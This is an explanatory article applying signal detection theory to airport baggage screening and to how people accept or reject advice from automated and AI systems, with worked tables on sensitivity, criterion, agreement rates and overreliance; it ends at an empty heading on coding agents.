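# Signal Detection Theory and Human Reliance on Automated and AI Advice

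## What does signal detection theory measure?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. It separately measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily that person says yes, which a simple accuracy score combines. Psychologists have applied it to hearing, memory, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts. Since the 1980s, researchers have also applied it to people who get help from a machine, such as an operator with an alarm or, more recently, a doctor with an AI system that reads scans. Such a person may be good at spotting the machine's mistakes or may tend to go along with it, and the two are easy to confuse.

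The theory grew out of radar engineering, where operators had to pick aircraft out of noisy signals, and out of psychophysics, the study of how physical events produce sensations. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the psychological side to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly heavier or lighter each time a person lifts it, because the nervous system is noisy. Statisticians and psychologists combined these ideas in the early 1950s, and David Green and John Swets set out the theory in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

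### A screener and a bag

An airport screener working without any aid looks at X-ray images of bags and decides whether to send each one for a hand search. The signal is a weapon in the bag, and "yes" means sending the bag for a search. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Screener says yes (search) | Screener says no (clear) |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapon in the bag** | Hit | Miss |
| **No weapon in the bag** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

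The hit rate is the share of bags with a weapon that the screener stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener stops. The miss rate and the correct-rejection rate follow from these two, since every bag with a weapon that the screener lets through is a miss and every harmless bag let through is a correct rejection. Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. For example, a screener who stops every bag without looking at any of them has a hit rate of 100%.

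Suppose that each image leaves the screener with a degree of suspicion that can be represented by a single number. A pistol lying flat among shirts produces a high number. The same pistol seen end-on behind a laptop produces a lower one, and a hairdryer at an unlucky angle may look more suspicious than either. Because the images vary and the screener's attention drifts, the suspicion values for thousands of bags spread out into two humps, one for harmless bags and one, further to the right, for bags with weapons. The humps overlap, so no rule can sort the bags perfectly. Wixted stresses that errors in this model are not guesses, since the hairdryer, for example, really did look like a gun.

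The screener can choose a cut-off, called the criterion, and search every bag whose suspicion value lies above it and clear the rest. The hit rate is the share of the area under the weapon curve that lies to the right of the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the corresponding share for the harmless curve. In the standard version of the theory, the equal-variance normal model, both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

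Signal detection theory also applies when the evidence is easy to see. O'Brien and Feldman's *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* describes an operator who reads numbers off a gauge and judges whether a system is failing. The numbers are clear, but healthy and failing systems produce overlapping ranges of them, just as a height of 5 feet 6 inches could belong to a man or a woman. In the paper's simulated system, readings averaged 3 in normal running and 4 in a malfunction, with a standard deviation of 1.54 in both cases. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages measured in standard deviations, which here is 1/1.54, or about 0.65.

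### Getting d′ and c from two rates

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to calculate the distance between a screener's two curves of suspicion, which can't be measured directly. The calculation uses the function z, which turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The value z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

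The two measures are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is sensitivity. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate instead.) The second is the criterion. If the middle of the harmless curve is at 0, the middle of the weapon curve is at d′, and the cut-off is at x, all in standard deviations, then the cut-off is d′ − x below the middle of the weapon curve, so z(hit rate) = d′ − x. Similarly, z(false-alarm rate) = −x. Subtracting cancels x, so z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = d′ whatever cut-off the screener uses.

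Adding the two z values instead, then halving the sum and changing its sign, gives c = x − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves, where they cross. So c is zero when the screener leans neither way, negative when the screener leans towards yes, and positive when the screener leans towards no.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with d′ = 2 and c = −0.5. The table shows this case alongside three other cut-offs for the same d′. The last column assumes that half of the bags contain a weapon.

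| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (reluctant) | 69% | 7% | 81% |
| 0 (neutral) | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| −0.5 (ready) | 93% | 31% | 81% |
| −1 (very ready) | 98% | 50% | 74% |

When the criterion moves from neutral to −0.5, the screener catches nine more of every hundred weapons and searches fifteen more of every hundred harmless bags. The screener's ability to tell a dangerous bag from a harmless one has not changed, because z(93.32%) − z(30.85%) = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, as before. But the hit rate has risen and the share of correct decisions has fallen slightly, so anyone who judged that ability by either measure alone would wrongly conclude that it had changed.

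Professional screeners can shift their criterion when asked. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 certified screeners examined 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item. They judged half of the images as they would at a checkpoint. For the other half, they were told to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The analysis excludes ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the other 21, the hit rate for items familiar from training rose from 79% to 90%, and the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Calculated from those average rates, c fell from about +0.27 to −0.30. Sensitivity stayed roughly the same, slipping from 2.25 to 2.01, which suggests that the two curves are not quite equally wide.

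In the same experiment, screeners were less sensitive to items that were new to them, which made up half of the prohibited items. Under the normal instruction, they caught 58% of the new items and 79% of the familiar ones, with the same 9% false alarm rate, so d′ was 1.63 for new items and 2.25 for familiar ones. Telling screeners to be stricter raised hits on new items to 71% but also led to more needless searches. Learning what the new items look like could raise hits without raising false alarms.

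Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion. The decline can look like tiredness reducing their sensitivity, and if that were the cause, remedies for a changed criterion would fail.

### The ROC curve

Each row of the table above gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the bowed line these pairs form as the cut-off moves from one end of the evidence to the other, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. A very reluctant screener is at the bottom left, where there are few hits and few false alarms, and a very ready one is at the top right, where there are many of both.

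Each value of d′ has its own curve. When d′ = 0, the curve is a straight diagonal on which the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the screener does no better than chance. As d′ grows, the curve bends towards the top left corner, where the screener would catch every weapon and stop no harmless bag. Changing the criterion moves the screener along the same curve, and only a change in sensitivity moves the screener to a different one.

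The area under the curve is a second measure of sensitivity. It is the share of pairs a screener would get right if shown two bags at once, one with a weapon and one without, and asked which is which. The area ranges from 50% for chance performance to 100%, and is 92% when d′ = 2.

Researchers can trace a real person's curve by shifting their criterion through instructions, rewards or the proportion of signals. It is quicker to ask the person how sure they are of each judgment. If the screener rates each bag from 1 (certainly harmless) to 5 (certainly a weapon), the researcher can count only the 5s as yes, then the 4s and 5s, and so on, to get four points on the curve from a single session.

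### Where the criterion should be

The best criterion depends on the base rate (how often the signal occurs among all cases) and on how serious each kind of error is. In the table, the neutral criterion gives the most correct decisions because half of the bags contained a weapon and every error counted the same. Neither is true at real checkpoints. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best criterion for any combination of base rate and error seriousness, using baggage screening as an example.

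Suppose that after looking at an image the screener puts the chance of a weapon at p. Clearing the bag risks a miss, at an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Searching it risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Searching is the better choice when the odds of a weapon, p/(1 − p), exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. ("Cost" here means how much worse the wrong answer is than the right one for that kind of bag.)

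Those odds have two ingredients. One is the base rate. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often an image this suspicious comes from a bag with a weapon than from a harmless bag. On the graph it is the height of the weapon curve at that point divided by the height of the harmless curve. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the two together. Rearranged, the advice to the screener is to search whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

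β* = (odds against a signal) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

For two normal curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at any point is d′ times the distance of that point from the midpoint. The best criterion is therefore

c* = ln β* / d′

The unstarred β and c describe the criterion a person actually uses. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, c = −0.5 and d′ = 2 give ln β = −1 and β = 0.37. A screener with these values searches some bags that look more like harmless ones than dangerous ones. With weapons in half the bags, this would be the right policy if a miss were about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

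Now let only one bag in 100 contain a weapon, with d′ still at 2. The odds against a weapon are 99 to 1.

| Cost of a miss | β* | Best criterion (c*) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 99 | +2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 99 times a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,000 times a false alarm | 0.099 | −1.16 | 98% | 56% |

The first row is correct if a needless search is as bad as a missed weapon, though the result looks absurd. Under that assumption, this screener does best by letting nine weapons in ten through, because catching more would mean stopping far too many innocent travellers. The screener should search less readily when weapons are rare and more readily when missing one is worse. In the last row, the harm of a miss outweighs the rarity so heavily that the screener searches more than half of all harmless bags.

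The best criterion, c*, also depends on sensitivity, because its formula has d′ in the denominator. The weaker the evidence, the further c* moves from neutral, and the more the decision should depend on the base rate and how bad each kind of error is. If one bag in 100 contains a weapon and misses and false alarms are equally bad, a screener with d′ = 4 should catch about 80% of the weapons, while one with d′ = 1 should hardly ever call for a search.

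Actual base rates are far lower than one in 100. The US Transportation Security Administration stopped 6,678 firearms at airport checkpoints in 2024 and screened over 2 billion carry-on items (TSA, 2025). That is roughly one firearm for every 300,000 items, although it counts only the guns that officers found. At those odds, even a neutral criterion makes sense only if a miss is some 300,000 times as bad as a needless search, which it may be. But a screener can't easily feel the difference between odds of 1,000 to 1 and 300,000 to 1, and Landy reports that people are poor at finding the best criterion when base rates are far from even. They typically move it in the right direction, but not far enough to match the formula.

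It is well established that people do move their criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target that was sometimes common (in 40 to 60% of images) and sometimes rare (1 to 30%). When targets were rare, searchers became much more reluctant to say yes. The shift in c was a standardised difference of 1.80, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The size of the criterion shift is probably somewhat inflated, since smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, but its direction is hardly in doubt. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which screeners at work often do not. Searchers miss more of the rare targets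 mainly because they demand more evidence before saying yes, and whether that is a mistake depends on how serious a miss is.

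## How does accepting or rejecting advice become a detection problem?

Suppose the airport screener now has an aid, a program that analyzes the same X-ray image and shows either "weapon" or "harmless" before the screener decides. Researchers define the signal the screener is trying to detect in two ways. In the state-detection set-up, the signal is a weapon in the bag, and the aid's message is one more piece of evidence about it. In the advice-checking set-up, the signal is that the aid's message is correct, so saying yes means accepting the message, whether it is "weapon" or "harmless".

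### Ten bags, scored twice

The table shows the same ten decisions scored both ways. Five of the bags contain a weapon. The aid is right about seven bags, and the screener, who makes the final decision, is right about six.

| Bag | Contents | Aid's message | Screener | State detection | Advice checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapon | "Weapon" | Searches | Hit | Hit |
| 2 | Weapon | "Weapon" | Searches | Hit | Hit |
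| 3 | Weapon | "Weapon" | Clears | Miss | Miss |
| 4 | Weapon | "Harmless" | Clears | Miss | False alarm |
| 5 | Weapon | "Harmless" | Clears | Miss | False alarm |
| 6 | Harmless | "Harmless" | Clears | Correct rejection | Hit |
| 7 | Harmless | "Harmless" | Clears | Correct rejection | Hit |
| 8 | Harmless | "Harmless" | Clears | Correct rejection | Hit |
| 9 | Harmless | "Harmless" | Searches | False alarm | Miss |
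| 10 | Harmless | "Weapon" | Clears | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |

The screener's weapon decisions have a hit rate of 2 in 5 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 5, so c is +0.55. When the same decisions are scored as responses to advice, the screener accepted 5 of the 7 correct messages and 2 of the 3 wrong ones, so c is −0.50. Ten cases are far too few to estimate anyone's criterion, but the calculation is the same for larger samples. Researchers often call a negative c "liberal" and a positive c "conservative". This screener is conservative about searching bags and liberal about accepting advice, which is consistent because most of the accepted messages were "harmless".

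Overreliance, or accepting wrong advice, is always a false alarm in the advice-checking set-up. In the state-detection set-up, it is a miss if the aid wrongly showed "harmless" and a false alarm if it wrongly showed "weapon". The screener missed the weapon in bag 3 by rejecting the aid's message and the one in bag 4 by accepting it, so a manager can't tell from a count of missed weapons whether screeners follow the aid too much or too little.

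Interpreting a published result depends on which meaning of "liberal" it uses. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some saw recommendations from the language model GPT-4, which were right 70% of the time. A hit meant finding a theme that was there, so this is a state-detection study. Recommendations lowered c without reliably changing d′. Benk and Miller describe this shift as liberal, meaning that people needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The shift doesn't by itself mean that people accepted more advice, since accepting a recommendation of "no theme" would have raised c.

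Scoring advice as accepted or rejected works best when the decision has only two possible answers. A doctor choosing among several diagnoses may reject a wrong suggestion and then pick another wrong one, so a correct rejection does not guarantee a correct decision.

### Which response counts as yes?

Here, a hit in the advice-checking set-up always means accepting correct advice, and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. A negative c then means a readiness to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention.

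Other papers reverse this and treat the AI's error as the signal. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), response bias is therefore the tendency to report errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes a way to test people who work with an AI assistant, in which a hit is an error that the person corrects and a false alarm is a true statement that the person changes.

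The error-based hit rate is 1 minus the acceptance-based false-alarm rate, because catching an error means rejecting wrong advice. The error-based false-alarm rate is 1 minus the acceptance-based hit rate. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), d′ stays the same and c changes sign. For example, someone who accepts 80% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice has a d′ of 1.37 and a c of −0.16. In the error-based version, this person has a hit rate of 70%, a false-alarm rate of 20%, the same d′, and a c of +0.16. If a study uses the error-based version, the participants it describes as "conservative" may therefore be people who tend to accept advice.

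Studies also differ in which cases they count. Berger and colleagues calculate both rates only from cases where the person's own first answer differed from the AI's. This is sensible for studying what people do when they disagree with an AI, but it changes d′ as well as c. For example, a screener with d′ = 2 might normally search any bag whose suspicion value is above the midpoint, but lower the cut-off by one standard deviation when the aid shows "weapon". The screener's d′ for checking advice is 2 across all the bags with that message (derived in the next part), but 1.3 across only the bags the screener would otherwise have cleared. It is lower because leaving out the bags on which screener and aid agreed removes much of the difference between right and wrong advice. The two figures are therefore not comparable, even though they describe the same behaviour.

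### Why catching errors depends on the screener's own d′

Under one assumption, checking a machine's advice is the same skill as finding weapons, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Zero is midway between the peaks of the screener's two suspicion curves, so bags with weapons average +d′/2 and harmless bags average −d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The screener's cut-off after seeing the message "weapon" is c. The function Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the normal curve into the share of the area under the curve below that position.

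1. When the aid shows "weapon", the advice is correct exactly when a weapon is there. Accepting the advice means searching the bag, which the screener does when the suspicion value is above c.
2. Assume that the aid's mistakes are independent of the screener's own evidence. That is, among bags with weapons, those the aid flags look no more and no less suspicious to the screener than those it misses, and the same goes for harmless bags.
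3. The weapons that the aid flags then look to the screener like weapons in general, with an average of +d′/2. The screener accepts correct advice with probability Φ(d′/2 − c).
4. The harmless bags that the aid flags look like harmless bags in general, with an average of −d′/2. The screener accepts wrong advice with probability Φ(−d′/2 − c).
5. Taking z of each probability and subtracting gives (d′/2 − c) − (−d′/2 − c) = d′.

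The screener's sensitivity to the aid's errors therefore equals their sensitivity to weapons without the aid. With d′ = 2 and a cut-off of −0.5, the screener accepts 93% of correct "weapon" messages and 31% of wrong ones. These match the screener's hit and false-alarm rates for weapons without an aid at the same cut-off.

When the aid says "harmless", accepting its advice means clearing the bag, so the screener accepts when the suspicion value is below the cut-off. The result is again d′, but a high cut-off for searching means a readiness to accept. Someone who tends to go along with the aid will therefore have a low cut-off after "weapon" and a high one after "harmless". A cut-off that moves with the message is called a contingent criterion. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) call this the usual account of how people use yes-or-no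 aids. If a person is readier to accept one message than the other, pooling the two lowers the measured d′ a little. For example, a screener with d′ = 2 whose advice-checking criterion is −1 for "weapon" and 0 for "harmless" would have a pooled d′ of 1.78, if each message made up half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice.

The proof also assumes that seeing the message doesn't change how well the screener looks at the image, but an aid might distract people or make them lazy. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 volunteers who rated how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. Each pair carried one label for half of them and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels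 were useless as evidence. These volunteers still moved their ratings towards the label by a full step on a seven-point scale, but they told matching faces from non-matching ones as well as the volunteers without labels did. The labels therefore shifted the criterion without changing sensitivity, as the proof requires. The task had no time limit, though, and people in a hurry might well look less carefully once they had seen an answer.

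The formulas do not include the aid's accuracy. A screener with d′ = 2 separates right from wrong advice equally well whether the aid is right 70% or 99% of the time. The aid's accuracy should, however, change the screener's criterion.

### Shared mistakes and extra cues

Independence between the screener's and the program's errors is a strong assumption, because both may mistake a hairdryer for a pistol for the same reason.

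Suppose that d′ is 2, so weapons average +1 on the screener's scale and harmless bags average −1. The harmless bags that fool the aid are an unusually gun-like selection, and suppose that they average −0.2. The distance that matters for checking a "weapon" message is then from −0.2 to +1, so d′ for checking falls from 2 to 1.2. With a cut-off at zero, the screener still accepts 84% of correct messages but now accepts 42% of wrong ones, where independence would have given 16%. The screener hasn't become worse at finding weapons in general. (Overlap would also make the weapons that the aid catches look somewhat more obvious to the screener, which wins back part of the loss. The example leaves that out.)

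In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Robert Sorkin and David Woods modelled a human and an automated monitor watching partially correlated noisy channels. A model in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* treats human and machine judgments as correlated normal variables and estimates their correlation from data.

Recent studies find that people's errors overlap moderately with those of AI models. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images. Across 999 images, the correlation between a human and a model being right was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found error correlations of 0.41 between humans and models and 0.60 between two models in judgments about AI safety. In that study, committees of three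 people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two to follow would have been right about 78% of the time, compared with 87% if their errors had been independent. Because a model's errors overlap less with people's than with another model's, these results suggest that a person would be a better checker than an equally accurate second model.

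Ten data sets pooled by Berger and colleagues, ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes, give a rough idea of how much the overlap lowers d′. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and people's own answers differed from it, and in another 13%, the AI was wrong and their answers differed. So their own answers matched the AI's about 73% of the time when it was right and 43% when it was wrong, giving a d′ of about 0.8. Equally accurate people whose mistakes were independent of the AI's would have matched it 69% and 31% of the time, for a d′ of 1.0. Some of the gap probably arises because certain cases, and certain whole data sets, are hard for everyone.

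Overlap can also lead people to overvalue agreement with the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as independent when it partly rests on the same information as their own judgment, and so counts the shared evidence twice. A screener who finds the hairdryer suspicious and then sees "weapon" would feel confirmed, although the aid may only have reacted to the same outline.

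Other information can raise d′ for checking above the screener's own d′. The screener may know that the aid often fails on bags with laptops, or the aid may show how confident it is. Such a cue helps if it differs between the aid's right and wrong messages, and Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show that AI confidence of this kind improves people's decisions. When the cue is normally distributed and independent of the screener's own evidence, the best combination of the two has

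d′ for checking = √(d′ of own evidence² + d′ of cue²)

A screener with d′ = 1 who also had an equally informative cue would reach a d′ of 1.41. Bringing the screener in the hairdryer example back from 1.2 to 2 would take a cue with a d′ of 1.6, which would have to be more informative about the aid's mistakes than the screener's own look at the image.

### Experts, novices and aids that are better than their users

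If checking advice depends mainly on a person's own d′, experts should be good at it and novices bad at it, even if neither knows anything about AI. Whether they should also accept different amounts of advice depends on the best criterion. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the rule for when both kinds of error are equally bad. After the message "weapon", β* is the odds against a weapon given that message, and c* = ln β* / d′ as before. The table assumes that mistakes are independent and that 90% of "weapon" messages are correct, which makes β* 1/9.

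| Person's own d′ | Best criterion | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (novice) | −2.20 | 99.7% | 96% | 90% |
| 2 | −1.10 | 98% | 54% | 93% |
| 3 (expert) | −0.73 | 99% | 22% | 97% |

Accepting every message would give 90% correct decisions, so the novice's judgment adds almost nothing. The novice is also right to accept nearly all the wrong advice, because such weak evidence is seldom strong enough to justify overruling an aid that is right nine times in ten. High overreliance is therefore not always a sign of carelessness. Li and Steyvers describe the limiting case, in which a person who performs at chance should always defer to the AI.

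Real experts and novices may differ in their criterion as well. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that experts tend to discount even superior recommendations while novices tend to follow even poor ones. An expert can then be less accurate than a novice despite having a higher d′. Suppose an expert with d′ = 2 judges every bag as if there were no aid, with a cut-off of zero, and a novice with d′ = 1 uses a cut-off of −1.5 after the message "weapon". The expert catches 84% of the wrong messages and the novice 16%. But the expert also rejects 16% of the correct messages, against the novice's 2%, and correct messages are nine times as common. The expert is therefore right about 84% of the time and the novice about 90%.

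The evidence that expertise moves the criterion is mixed. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how they used advice. Benk and Miller found that task knowledge raised sensitivity but had no effect on c, and they conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to recommendations. However, their participants were members of the public who varied in knowledge of word puzzles, and their c measures readiness to say that a theme is present. That c could stay the same even if experts were more reluctant than novices to accept both advice that a theme is present and advice that it is absent.

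The same reasoning applies to an AI that is better at the task than its user. Suppose the user has a d′ of 1 and the AI a d′ of 3, half the bags contain weapons, and each uses a neutral criterion when working alone. The user alone is right 69% of the time and the AI 93%. Out of 1,000 messages from the AI, 933 are right and 67 are wrong. If the user's criterion for checking the advice is −1, which is already quite accepting, the user catches 21 of the errors but overturns 62 correct messages. The final decisions are right 89% of the time, which is much better than the user alone but worse than the AI alone. With the best criterion, −2.64, the user would catch about one error and overturn about one correct message, so checking would be nearly pointless. Aided sensitivity, the d′ of the final decisions about weapons, would then be about 3, but the user's d′ for checking the AI would still be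 1, so high aided sensitivity is not evidence that the user can spot the AI's mistakes.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, report results that fit this pattern. In one data set, 101 people matched faces with 76% accuracy alone and 85% with help from a simulated recognition system that was 97.6% accurate. The system made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while the people using it made 12 or 13 on average, so on average at least ten of their mistakes must have come from rejecting correct advice. Most participants would have done better by accepting all of the system's advice. In a second experiment, with a system that was 95% accurate, a small group of participants got every pair right, which they could not have done by always accepting the advice. In the model's terms, they needed either a high d′ of their own or some cue to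 when the system fails, and perhaps some luck.

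## What do agreement rates hide?

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of all cases in which a person's final decision matches the advice. A company can calculate it from its logs without knowing which advice was right. But because the calculation doesn't separate right advice from wrong, the rate mixes together how accurate the AI is, how well the user can tell right advice from wrong, and how readily the user accepts advice.

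Take a task with only two possible answers. Let p be the AI's accuracy, H the share of correct advice that the user accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. Then

agreement rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

final accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

The formulas differ only in the last term, because accepting wrong advice adds to agreement while rejecting it adds to accuracy. H and F depend on the user's d′ and c for checking advice. The first row of the table shows a user with a modest d′ and a neutral criterion, and each other row changes one thing from the first.

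| | Agreement rate | AI errors caught | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 80% of the time, d′ = 1, c = 0 | 61% | 69% | 69% |
| AI right 90% of the time | 65% | 69% | 69% |
| d′ = 2 | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| c = −0.5 | 77% | 50% | 77% |

Agreement rises in every case, so a company that saw a rise after an update couldn't tell from that alone whether the AI had improved, its users had become better at judging its advice, or they had only become more willing to accept it. The largest rise comes from this greater willingness (a more lenient criterion), which also lets through the most errors.

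Final accuracy alone doesn't show how people rely on the AI either. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that two design changes can seem equally effective even when one makes people override the AI more often and the other less often.

### Two users who agree equally often

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of every 100 cases. One user accepts 80% of its advice at random. This user accepts 64 of the 80 correct answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so d′ is 0. Another user examines each case and accepts 76 of the correct answers and 4 of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Both users agree with the AI 80 times, but the random user makes 68 correct decisions and the careful one makes 92. The random user would make 80 correct decisions by accepting everything.

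More extreme cases are possible. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who accepts 70% of its advice. Final accuracy is 100% if the person rejects only the wrong advice, and 40% if they reject only correct advice.

When the AI's accuracy is known, an agreement rate does put limits on the person's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person can beat an AI with accuracy p only by agreeing with it in more than 2p − 1 of cases. If the AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who agrees with it less than 80% of the time must do worse than the AI alone. They reject more than 20 of every 100 answers, and at most 10 of those can be wrong, so they reject more right answers than wrong ones.

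People can also agree with an AI without relying on it. Someone who never sees the advice but is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would match the AI in 68% of cases. To address this, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Like Berger and colleagues, they leave out every case in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's, since nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions don't include a separate first judgment, and that people may anchor on an answer they have already given.

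### When a weak checker should agree almost always

If an AI is right 90% of the time and all errors are equally bad, the novice in the earlier table (d′ = 1) does best with a criterion of about −2.2. The novice then agrees with the AI 99% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the novice corrects four or five of the AI's errors and overturns three of its correct answers, for a final accuracy of 90.1%.

This user would do much worse with a neutral criterion, the obvious alternative. They would catch 69 of the 100 errors but overturn 278 of the 900 correct answers, so agreement would fall to 65% and accuracy to 69%. Yet an auditor who saw 99% agreement might well conclude that the user wasn't checking.

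Schoeffer and colleagues suggest treating agreement above the AI's accuracy as over-reliance, since some of the accepted advice must then be wrong. By that definition, the user with 99% agreement over-relies. But if that user cut agreement to 90%, with a criterion of about −0.94, final accuracy would drop to 87%. Matching agreement to the AI's accuracy is ideal only for someone who can tell right advice from wrong perfectly. The best agreement rate falls towards 90% as the user gets better at telling them apart, from 99% at a d′ of 1 to 94% at 2 and 91% at 3, so among people who set their criterion well, those who agree less are better at judging the advice.

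The analysis so far treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, as it might be if the AI were clearing patients to go home. Correct advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, which favours accepting, but the greater harm of accepting wrong advice slightly outweighs this. β* is therefore 10/9, and the best criterion is about +0.1.

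Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, calculate the expected value of any criterion by multiplying the value of each of the four outcomes by how often it occurs and adding the results. The last column of the table does this for 1,000 cases, counting 1 for each correct answer the user rejects and 10 for each wrong answer the user accepts. The user's d′ is 1 throughout.

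| Criterion (c) | Agreement rate | AI errors caught | Good advice rejected | Final accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 99% | 4% | 0.3% | 90% | 958 |
| 0 | 65% | 69% | 31% | 69% | 586 |
| +0.11 | 62% | 73% | 35% | 66% | 584 |

Moving from the most accurate criterion to the least costly one lowers accuracy from 90% to 66% but cuts the total cost by 39%. An employer who rewarded this user for accuracy would therefore encourage the more harmful behaviour. Rejecting a third of all good advice is still costly, but this user can reject less of it only by accepting more errors. A user with a d′ of 3 would catch 94% of the errors while rejecting only 7% of the good advice, for a total cost of 127.

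### Should users be warned or trained?

Shifting the criterion to reduce overreliance risks causing underreliance, and vice versa. Low sensitivity causes both. At a neutral criterion, someone with a d′ of 2 accepts 16% of wrong advice and rejects 16% of correct advice, while someone with a d′ of 1 does each 31% of the time. Lynn and colleagues write that, for decisions in general, uncertain evidence leads to mistakes whatever the bias.

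Two hypothetical teams each accept half of the wrong advice they get. Team A has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of −1, while Team B has a d′ of 0.5 and a criterion of −0.25. A manager warns both teams to be more sceptical, and each team's criterion rises by one standard deviation.

| | Accepts wrong advice | Rejects correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Team A before the warning | 50% | 2% |
| Team A after the warning | 16% | 16% |
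| Team B before the warning | 50% | 31% |
| Team B after the warning | 16% | 69% |

Judged by overreliance alone, the warning worked equally well for both teams, but team B now rejects more than two-thirds of the correct advice. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and accepting wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting correct advice. The warning then reduces the total harm from these errors by 39% for team A but increases it by 5% for team B. Team B needs a higher d′, perhaps through training or better information about each case. If its d′ rose to 2 with no change in criterion, it would accept 23% of wrong advice and reject 11% of correct advice, making both errors less common.

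The manager could have predicted this from the rates measured before the warning. Because the best c depends on d′, Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, recommend comparing ln β, which equals c × d′, when people differ in sensitivity. With these costs and this AI, the best β (β*) is 1. Team A's β was 0.14, so it was far too ready to accept the AI's advice. Team B's was 0.88, close to the best value, so its criterion was not the main problem.

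*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. This fits team A, but not team B or the user with 99% agreement, who accepts 96% of wrong advice even though their criterion is the best possible for accuracy. The paper rightly recommends that tests include true but surprising statements alongside the errors, because counting only the errors people caught would reward them for doubting everything.

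### Approval rates in coding agents

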